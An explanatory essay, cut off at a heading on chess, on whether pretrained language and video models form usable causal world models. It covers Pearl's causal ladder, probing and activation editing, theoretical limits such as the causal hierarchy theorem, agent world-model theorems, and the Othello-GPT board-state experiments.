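# Whether large pretrained models acquire usable causal world models

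## What a causal world model is and what would make it usable

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of an environment's state and how it changes, which a system uses to produce its outputs. A causal world model also represents which things in the environment depend on which, so that its predictions stay accurate when someone intervenes. Engineers sometimes build such a model into a system. Developers train large pretrained models, however, to predict words or frames in enormous collections of text or video, without designing any part of the network to represent the world. These models still answer many questions about causes correctly and continue filmed scenes plausibly, and researchers disagree about how they do it.

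The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sets out the disagreement in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of people and their world. Sceptics such as Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun attribute the models' performance to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. The models might also rely on a large stock of shortcuts. Mitchell's example is an image classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photographs. The classifier did well on photographs like those it was trained on, but it would tend to misclassify a harmless mole photographed next to a ruler.

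### Interventions, counterfactuals and the causal ladder

The ruler predicts malignancy without causing it, and the theory of causal models gives exact terms for that difference. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines it as having four parts: background variables set outside the model, the variables the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Drawing values for the background variables and then running the functions in order gives every other variable its value.

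The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the functions with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if somebody presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat variable (1 if there is meat on the grill, 0 if not). An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, overriding its usual causes. To model this, we replace X's equation with the constant x and leave all the other equations unchanged. If the gas is on high and somebody forces the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare instead of well done. The gas level stays high, because changing an effect does not change its causes.

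A barometer shows how far seeing and doing can come apart. (A version of the example from Jeffrey (1969) appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*.) Let air pressure be low half the time. The barometer reads low exactly when pressure is low, and a storm follows with probability 0.8 under low pressure and 0.1 under high pressure. Someone who sees a low reading can infer low pressure, so

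P(storm | reads low) = 0.8.

Now let someone push the needle to low by hand. The equation that tied the barometer to the pressure is gone, the pressure is still low only half the time, and

P(storm | do(reads low)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

Pushing the needle to high gives 0.45 as well. The reading is an excellent predictor of storms and has no effect on them whatever.

A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular case if one variable had been different. Suppose the barometer read low yesterday, showing that the pressure was low, and a storm came. The storm would still have come if someone had held the needle at high, because the needle has no influence on the pressure or on anything else that causes storms. But the probabilities above don't determine how likely the storm would have been if the pressure had been high. One day in ten would be stormy under high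 pressure, and eight in ten under low pressure. If all the days that would be stormy under high pressure would also be stormy under low pressure, the answer is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If none of them would, which is physically implausible but consistent with the probabilities, the answer is 0. These two versions of the model agree about every observation and every experiment, and differ only in how the noise works.

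Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the theory of causal models, sorted the questions a model might answer into three levels, known as the causal ladder. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note, gives each level a symbol and an activity. Association, P(y|x), corresponds to seeing, as in "How likely is a customer who buys toothpaste to buy floss?" Intervention, P(y|do(x)), corresponds to doing, as in "What happens to sales if the shop doubles the price?" The counterfactual level corresponds to imagining, as in "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but information from a lower level does not in general settle questions higher up. For instance, old sales records alone don't settle what would happen if the shop doubled the price, because the customers in them never faced that price.

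Getting the level wrong can reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Physicians prescribe it mainly to people with hypertension, a symptom that only resistant patients show. Among those who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everyone. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. A network trained on this population's medical records could predict survival very well and still lead the official to choose the worse policy of treating everyone.

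### How the models learn, and how researchers look inside

Developers train a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is repeated over an immense amount of text. Video models learn from footage in a similar way. The network produces the next frame, or restores frames that the developers have covered with noise, and the training procedure reduces the difference between its output and the real clip. Some versions also take actions as input. *WoW* (2025) describes training these on examples that each contain an observation, an action and the observation that followed, where the error is typically the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome.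 *WoW* adds that this objective compels a model to internalise physical laws and causal relationships, but that is a conjecture about what training does, since the objective itself contains only prediction error.

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict some quantity from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, gives the formula for a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are weights that researchers fit, and g turns the result into the prediction ŷ, such as a probability. In an activation edit, researchers change activations during a run to see how the output changes. Radford and colleagues did both in 2017 with a network trained to predict the next character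 of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when they held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

One common edit copies activations from one run of a model into another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes an example. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", and it outputs "Berlin". Finally, they repeat the Germany run but replace one component's activations with those stored from the France run. If the output switches to "Paris", that component carries information about the country, and the rest of the network uses that information.

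### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe alone can't establish that last point, because information can sit in a network's activations as a leftover of earlier processing that no later step reads. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use the causal ladder to argue that probes yield evidence at the level of association, while edits yield evidence at the level of intervention. Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. A probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, and an edit can show that changing the layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. The edit doesn't show that the researchers have found the only mechanism, or that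 the effect will carry over to new attempts to get round the refusal.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) demonstrates this gap in a small network trained on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. For such a process, one can calculate exactly what probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden states and what it should then predict. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered the hidden-state probabilities from the activations almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. But editing the activations along the probe's directions barely changed the output, and the output's error against the correct answer was 0.21. The researchers then fitted probes with a penalty on large weights and kept the one whose edits worked best. Its decoding error was about forty times higher, but its edits reduced the output error to 0.002.

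Their explanation is a short piece of algebra. Along any one of the main directions in which activations vary, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the activations and the target, var is the variance of the activations in that direction, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight on the strength of a tiny covariance. In the small network, one direction with a variance of roughly 10⁻¹⁸ took up 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Testing on fresh sequences did not expose the fault, since the unpenalised probe still decoded better there. Emneby and colleagues saw a similar pattern for birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, but there the unpenalised probe also did worse on people outside its training set, so a routine check would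 have caught it.

I think this result counts both for and against probing studies in general. The small network did use the quantity, but the first probe had picked out the wrong directions.

 A failed edit therefore counts against a probe before it counts against the variable.

An edit can push activations to values that never occur in normal running, and so trigger pathways that the network does not ordinarily use. Copying values from a real run, as in the France and Germany case, reduces that risk. Researchers can also delete information instead of changing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed what a probe had found and measured the effect on behaviour. They found that a property's decodability was a poor guide to its importance for the task. Later work added that a deletion is not very informative unless it is complete and leaves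 unrelated information intact.

### What researchers have meant by "world model"

The term "world model" has several meanings. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the definition used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its actions: a predictive model of how an environment changes and how those changes depend on what the agent does. In that field the term often refers to a whole network built for this purpose, while in the dispute over pretrained models it refers to something that may or may not have formed inside a network built for prediction.

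Mitchell describes a useful scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, shows where they will be, but not what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. Answering that requires a simulator that includes gravitational forces.

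Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", offer criteria that an experimenter can check. They start from a world w, which some process of observation α turns into data: a camera films a room, or customers write reviews. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations. Those activations contain a world model if a simple function g reads off them the same thing that a simple description φ would give of the world itself:

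g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

For the review network, φ is a human reader's judgement of the writer's mood and g is the value of one neuron. Both functions have to be simple. Otherwise g could do all the modelling, and we would learn nothing about the network from the equation.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute it from the raw data. This excludes more than it might seem to, because a linear function can roughly recover some facts about the world from counts of which words occur together. The model is "emergent" only if it can't be computed just as simply from the output, as sentiment could be in a network trained to label sentiment. It is "causal" if it affects some aspect of the output, and "local" if it operates only for some range of inputs. Predictive accuracy is not a criterion. A program could predict every next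 board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game.

They deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so a network could meet all their conditions with only a model of state. Suppose a network that forecasts storms has readable variables for the air pressure and the barometer reading. Those variables model the state, but the forecast might depend on either one. In ordinary weather the forecasts would be identical, because the barometer tracks the pressure. The difference in causal mechanism shows only when someone moves the barometer's needle by hand, which changes a forecast based on the barometer but not one based on the pressure.

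### Four tests of a usable variable

An internal variable is usable, in the sense that matters for causal questions, if it passes four tests.

1. It is decodable: a simple probe reads it off the activations, including on inputs that played no part in fitting the probe.
2. The network uses it: editing it changes the outputs that ought to depend on it.
3. It is right under intervention: when something changes from outside, the outputs change as the correct causal model predicts.
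4. It is reusable: the same variable serves more than one task.

The second and third tests are easy to confuse, but Emneby and colleagues measure them separately. For the second, they measure how much the output changes after an edit, and for the third, how close it comes to the known correct answer. If an edit to the storm network's pressure variable changed the forecast a great deal but in the wrong direction, the variable would pass the second test and fail the third.

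For the third test, researchers must also decide what an edit represents. Suppose they set the storm network's barometer variable to low. The forecast should go to 0.8 if the edit represents an ordinary low reading, but to 0.45 if it represents someone moving the needle by hand. Causal abstraction, a method for testing whether parts of a network play the roles of variables in a simpler causal model, requires researchers to write down that prediction before they make the edit. Researchers can also run the test without editing the network, by giving it a description or video of a situation in which someone has interfered and checking the output. A correct output then counts in favour of the whole system, but doesn't show which internal variable, if any, produced it.

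A general variable differs from a single-purpose part in that the network reuses it across tasks. If the network has one variable for pressure, editing it should consistently change the storm forecast, the expected barometer reading and any advice about taking a boat out. Li and colleagues suspect that the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a local model, which works in some contexts but not others. Networks can also pass this test to varying degrees. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, researchers found an internal representation of the board that they can read and edit, along with various brittle heuristics that also shape the network's predictions.

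## Can prediction alone teach causal structure? The theoretical arguments

A system that learns only to predict may have no way to tell a cause from a mere correlate. The main formal support for this worry is the causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues. It states that data from one level of the causal ladder are almost never enough to answer every question at the levels above it. Suppose a log contains only the readings of the barometer described earlier and the storms that followed. This log could come from a world in which air pressure drives both the needle and the weather, or from one in which the needle itself causes the storms. Each combination of reading and storm has the same frequency in both worlds, but if someone pushes the needle to low, the chance of a storm is 0.45 in the first world and 0.8 in the second. A longer log would not help distinguish them, because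 it would only measure the same frequencies more precisely.

"Almost never" here means with probability zero. If someone draws the parameters of a structural causal model at random from a smooth distribution, then with probability one there is another model that gives every observation the same probability but predicts a different result for some intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, describe each step down the ladder as a kind of projection, which can map many different models to the same point.

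Confounding, where an unobserved factor drives a correlation, seems to count against the hope that bigger networks and more data will eventually yield causal knowledge, as Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche*. For example, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but a larger sample of students would not show whether a struggling student should work less. To find that out, researchers need either expert knowledge of which causal models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as experimental results.

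The theorem applies only to data with no assumptions added, though. The second half of Bareinboim and colleagues' chapter covers what people can infer from data together with partial knowledge of the causal graph. Their invented drug, for example, helps resistant patients and harms the rest. If health officials had recorded who was resistant, and knew that nothing else influenced both the prescription and survival, they could use ordinary medical records to work out the effect of treating everyone. So a predictor could still get causal structure from assumptions built into its design, or from data that contain more than passive observations of the world.

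### Variables that the data do not pick out

The log had separate columns for readings and storms, but a video has only pixels, so the network must form any variables itself. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot determine those variables either. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks a separate factor that generated the data.

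Take pictures of a disc whose size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each measured on a scale that makes it a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent standard normal variables, and they determine the size and brightness. A program that drew u₁ and u₂ at random and converted them would therefore produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell which pair generated them. The difference matters for interventions, because changing only the disc's size changes both u₁ and u₂. A network that had learned u₁ and u₂ would have no single variable for size.

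The theorem applies to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. For any such set, a second set of factors generates identical data, and *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that changing one factor in the first set changes every factor in the second. A representation that is disentangled for one set is therefore entangled for the other.

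*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) cautions that the task may still be feasible in practice. Real data may have structure that a learner can exploit if it has suitable inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences among the solutions that fit. Those biases have to favour solutions that match how the data arose. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, however, there seemed to be no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without supervision. More disentangled representations also did not seem to reduce the data needed to learn further tasks.

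Causal representation learning, the programme of Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), aims to learn representations that capture unknown causal structure, in the hope that they will generalise better to new settings (Richens and Everitt, 2024, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*). Such a learner has to find both the variables and the causal links between them. Language models have some help with the variables, since people have already coined words like "size" and "brightness" and use them separately. Silent video has no such labels, so finding the variables is probably harder there.

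### The causal parrots argument

Language models answer many causal questions correctly, so anyone who relies on the hierarchy theorem needs to explain how. The theorem rules out causal conclusions from observational data alone, but Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Causal Parrots* that models can still answer such questions because their training data may contain written causal facts. For example, an encyclopaedia states that altitude affects temperature, which a scientist could infer from measurements given suitable assumptions. A network that learns which words follow which can then produce the right answer without inferring anything from measurements. It will also pick up false statements, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

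Zečević and colleagues define a meta structural causal model. A model M₂ is meta with respect to another model M₁ if observations of M₂ are enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁.

Their example starts from a real correlation (r = 0.791) between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. They assume that national wealth causes both. In a simplified M₁, three fair coins stand for wealth, a taste for chocolate and scientific luck. Chocolate consumption is high if the wealth and taste coins both land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the wealth and luck coins both land heads. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many laureates, because their wealth coin must have landed heads. If a government forced everyone to eat a lot of chocolate, the probability of having many laureates would be 1/4, the same as for countries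 in general.

M₂ has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of M₁. That graph has arrows from wealth to chocolate and to laureates, and no arrow between chocolate and laureates. Looking at W is only an observation in M₂, but it reveals that chocolate has no effect on laureates in M₁, so the answer to the question about forced consumption is the base rate, 1/4. In a language model's training text, an article explaining that wealth accounts for the correlation would play the role of W.

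This construction proves that meta models exist. Zečević and colleagues only conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the training data contained the fact and giving that fact minimised the training error. A proof would have to identify the meta models behind the training text, show that the facts stated there are the lowest-error answers, and show that language models give those answers. Zečević and colleagues call the first two steps "arguably infeasible" and test only the third. Such benchmark scores can't show whether a model recited or inferred its answers unless those answers are missing from the training text.

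Even the example from Zečević and colleagues takes more than recitation, because W contains a graph, not the number 1/4. To get the number, a reader has to notice that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, conclude that the intervention changes nothing, and look up the base rate. A network that could do this for unfamiliar graphs would be reasoning causally from a premise it had read, much as a statistician does with a published result. Zečević and colleagues also write that a model is causal with respect to a query if it answers with the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from. By that standard, a model that only repeats what it has read is causal for every question it answers correctly. Their general claim that language models are not causal must therefore rest on questions whose answers nobody has written down, and the conjecture does not establish that models fail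 on those.

### Text that reports experiments

Text is only partly a passive record of the world. Drug trials, recipes, repair manuals and software bug reports describe what happened when people changed something. Developers collect this text without intervening on anything, so it is observational data about which words people write, but its content includes the results of interventions. Suppose the storm log contained a note from someone who had held the needle at low on a hundred randomly chosen days and counted 46 storms. The note would be strong evidence against the world in which the needle causes storms. The hierarchy theorem does not rule out that inference, because the note gives the reader second-level information about the weather. Such inferences can still be wrong, because people report their experiments selectively and sometimes make mistakes in them.

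Text can also convey how to run an experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied systems that learn only from recorded data but can act after training. They found that such systems can learn strategies for discovering and using causes, particularly when the training data include explanations.

A learner could be trained on records of people in unfamiliar houses who flip each switch in turn, watch which lamp comes on, and then light the room they want. The records reveal the wiring of those houses only, but a learner that copies the procedure can use it in a new house, where its own flips supply the interventional data. It can learn the procedure from passive data because predicting what a person does next, given everything that has happened so far, requires only associations.

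This reply does not cover cases where the people in the records had seen the wiring plans. They would have gone straight to the right switch, and a learner without the plans would have no procedure to copy. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and they leave open whether their result would hold in practice without their simplifying assumptions. They also expect systems that are trained further through their own actions to develop more robust causal strategies than purely passive ones.

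Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and argues that next-word training follows the logic of experiment. In John Stuart Mill's method of difference, an investigator compares two cases that differ in one circumstance and sees whether the outcome differs. Pietsch finds the same pattern in training text. "The English word 'dog' translates to the German" continues with "Hund". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the continuation to "chien", while replacing "word" with "token" changes nothing. A network that treats "German" as irrelevant, or "word" as relevant, will predict some of these sentences badly, and training will push its weights towards the correct pattern.

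Pietsch applies this to causes, using the example of a street that is wet exactly when it has rained. Whether people are wearing raincoats matches whether the street is wet in 95% of cases. A network that relies even slightly on raincoats will make errors that it could avoid by relying on rain alone, so training should teach it to ignore them. This argument holds if the input includes whether it has rained. If it doesn't, raincoats may be the best predictor available, and training will reward the network for using them.

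The method of difference requires what Pietsch calls homogeneity, that is, the cases compared must be alike in every other circumstance that might matter. For language models, this means assuming that everything relevant to the next word is in the preceding text or reflected in it. That assumption rules out the hidden common causes that create the problem.

There is also a difficulty about direction. In "The street is wet, so last night it must have", the wetness makes a difference to the next word, "rained", although in the world the rain caused the wetness. Pietsch accepts that the method works in the same way whether the link between circumstance and outcome is causal or a matter of definition. The mathematics of training points to the same limit. Suppose a context occurs N times, a certain word follows it in a fraction y of cases, and the network gives that word probability x. The training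 loss is

−N[y ln x + (1 − y) ln(1 − x)],

which is smallest when x = y. Perfect training therefore reproduces the frequency of each word given its context, a quantity on the lowest level of the ladder. The difference-making account explains how a network could discard many spurious cues, but without further assumptions about the text it does not close the gap between predicting and intervening.

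### What an agent needs to cope with interventions

Another approach starts from what a system can do and infers what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent performs well after many different changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct a causal model from its choices.

In Richens and Everitt's setup, an agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on some variables in the environment. The changes it faces are local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other: fixing its value, shifting it by a constant, or swapping true and false. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one intervention occurs with some probability and a different one occurs otherwise. It is told which intervention or mixture applies but cannot retrain. They compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients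 have received a treatment, and who has to work out how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

There are two further assumptions. The first is that the decision does not influence the environmental variables that affect utility, just as a forecast does not influence the weather. The second is that no single policy is best under every possible distribution of the environment, because an agent that could always follow the same policy would not need to know anything about the environment.

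The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a skipper has to choose between sailing and staying in port. Staying is worth 0, sailing in calm weather is worth 1, and sailing in a storm is worth −1. The skipper cannot see the barometer. An observer wants to find p, the probability of a storm when somebody has pushed the needle to low. The observer offers the skipper a mixture: with probability q somebody pushes the needle, and otherwise a storm is certain. The expected value of sailing is

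q(1 − 2p) − (1 − q).

When q is small, a good skipper stays in port. The observer raises q until the skipper switches to sailing, which happens where this expression equals zero. If the switch comes at q = 10/11, then 1 − 2p = 0.1 and p = 0.45. The same procedure for a needle pushed to high also gives 0.45, so the needle has no effect on storms. The observer has learned the effect of an intervention by watching the skipper's choices, without seeing the weather. A skipper who believed that needles cause storms would put p at 0.8 and refuse to sail at any q, and so would fail the theorem's standard of competence.

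Richens and Everitt extend this step by step to the whole network of causes. If the agent chooses optimally under all mixtures of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly influences utility. This holds for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, except those with finely tuned parameters. If an imperfect agent's regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, is at most δ, an observer can recover each conditional probability to within an error γ(δ), which is zero at δ = 0 and grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links.

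This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because good choices under interventions are already second-level information. The proof shows that they are enough to determine the rest of the second level, but it does not cover how the agent learned to make them. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn it, and so cannot adapt to all these changes.

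### What an agent needs to pursue long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion result about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can see which state it is in. After each action, each possible next state has a fixed transition probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then eventually another, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of success on every goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

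The proof again looks for a switch. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability P. The observer sets it an either-or goal: push the door 100 times, and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot has to show which option it is pursuing by its first action. When r is low, a capable robot bets on "more than r", and as r rises it changes to "at most r". If it changes at about r = 70, P must be about 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields the full table of transition probabilities, each with an error of at most

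√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this bound is about 0.075 with goals of 100 steps and 0.024 with goals of 1,000. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough, since the bound at 1,000 steps is about 0.07. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. With P = 0.001, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of 1,000 steps, it is about 0.0015, so a capable agent need not know that the event can happen.

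Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained from random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered tables were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals puts no bound on any transition probability. For example, a robot that has to open a door in one step only needs to identify whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It will push whether pushing succeeds 90% of the time or 30%, as long as pulling succeeds less often.

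The original proof also assumes that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that restriction for failure rates below one half. Some such limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r" would succeed half the time whatever the value of P. It would therefore achieve at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and shows that competence on a smaller class of goals is enough for the result to hold.

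### From the theorems to a pretrained network

Both theorems apply to a language or video model only if it performs well across the required range of interventions or goals. Researchers have to test for this, because high accuracy at predicting text does not establish it. A system that fails these tests might still have a good model of its environment but choose badly because it plans badly.

The result about short-sighted agents concerns systems that reveal only which action they prefer. A next-word predictor outputs probabilities, so the result does not establish that it has no need of a world model. A video model that predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action is itself an estimate of a transition function, however short its horizon. The result does show that success at choosing the next step is not enough to prove that a system has a world model.

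If a network passed every test of long-range competence, the observer would recover a transition function, which contains less information than a causal graph. Richens and colleagues point out that such a function almost never reveals which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. For example, if an environment's state consists of the air pressure and the barometer reading, the transition function gives the probability of each combination at the next moment, for each action. If one of the available actions moves the needle, the function contains the effects of that action. If none does, an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. Adapting to changes in the environment itself, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem, requires strictly more causal knowledge.

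The theorems also don't show that a network has found variables that people would recognise. The observer in the 2024 proof starts with a list of the environment's variables and a known utility function, and the observer in the 2025 proof starts with a list of states. Because these lists are supplied by hand, neither proof addresses Locatello and colleagues' problem of how to get from raw data to the right variables.

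The theorems also don't establish where in the network the world model is, or whether and how the network uses it. Richens and colleagues recover the transition function from the agent's choices without examining its activations. Since the activations produce the choices, they must contain the information, but it could be spread across the whole computation in a form no simple probe could read. A giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem. No real network could store such a table because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. A network therefore has to compress, and reusable internal variables would be an efficient way to do it. This makes such variables reasonable to look for but doesn't prove that they exist.

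Richens and colleagues argue that using activation edits to look for causal world models risks circular reasoning. Expecting a system to behave sensibly after someone edits its internal picture of the world is, they say, close to assuming that it already has a causal model. The risk is real if researchers take the sensible behaviour for granted, but much smaller in causal abstraction, where they commit to a prediction before the edit and the prediction can fail.

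## Board games: reading and editing the state of play inside a network

Board games suit this kind of test because their rules fix the right answer in advance. If researchers change one disc in a network's internal representation of the board, anyone who knows the rules can work out, before the network runs, which moves should become legal and which should stop being legal. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) tested networks trained on chess transcripts from the outside, using short prompts to check whether they kept track of the pieces. Li, Hopkins and colleagues then looked inside a network trained on a simpler game, Othello, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

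### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript of the moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out who owns each disc requires following all the captures.

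Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. They represented each of the 60 playable squares as a token and did not tell the network that a board existed or which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games collected online. The network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without any game that opened at the square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

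They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, while a small two-layer network used as a probe had an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of network was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the probe could not compute the board from just any activations that preserved some record of the moves.

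Even with that control, Othello-GPT may compute only part of the board state and the probe may compute the rest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises this worry about nonlinear probes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare it to a climate model in which a suitable classifier could find jet streams even if the program had no variable for them.

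Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They picked one disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read that disc as the other colour:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α is the step size. They had to repeat the edit from a middle layer onwards, because later layers drew on unedited information and partly restored the original disc.

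To score an edit, they took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the legal moves it missed plus the illegal ones it included. Over 1,000 boards that can occur in play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the network's original predictions were scored against the edited board. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network's training data contained no game leading to those boards, so it could not have produced the right moves by recalling one.

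### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With those labels, a linear probe on the same network was up to 99.6% accurate. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game would have been 61.8% accurate.

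Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s × t = 1 and white when s × t = −1. No weighted sum of s and t equals their product in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from a network that stores only s and t. It can still identify empty squares. In Li and colleagues' data, 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time, close to what their linear probes achieved.

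*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) sets a harder baseline by predicting the board from the placement of discs alone, ignoring every capture. This baseline is about 80% accurate. The linear colour probe scored only 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes captures. The linear probe that classifies discs as mine or theirs scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the placement baseline and a perfect score.

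The linear code also makes editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues skip the repeated adjustments and add a single vector at each layer:

x′ = x + αp,

where p is the probe's direction for the desired state of one square and α sets the strength of the push.

Take a game in which black has opened at C5, with letters for rows and numbers for columns. The move captures D5, so black now holds C5, D4, D5 and E5, and white holds only E4. White, who moves next, has three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6. For the network, D5 is "yours". To flip it, a researcher adds the vector for "D5 is mine". If D5 were white, C6 would no longer be legal, because a disc there would have nothing to trap. White could now use D5 as the far end of a line, which would make B5, D3 and F5 legal. The correct set is therefore B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, and the edit succeeds fully if those are the network's five most probable moves.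 (This board could not occur in a real game, since the opening move always captures a disc.)

Across 1,000 test cases, flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Pushing a square towards "empty" left an average of 0.02 errors. So the variables are decodable, the network uses them, and the next move changes as the rules require. Both teams checked only that next move, so their results do not show whether a flipped disc would stay flipped, or could later be captured, if the game went on.

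### Other networks, and chess

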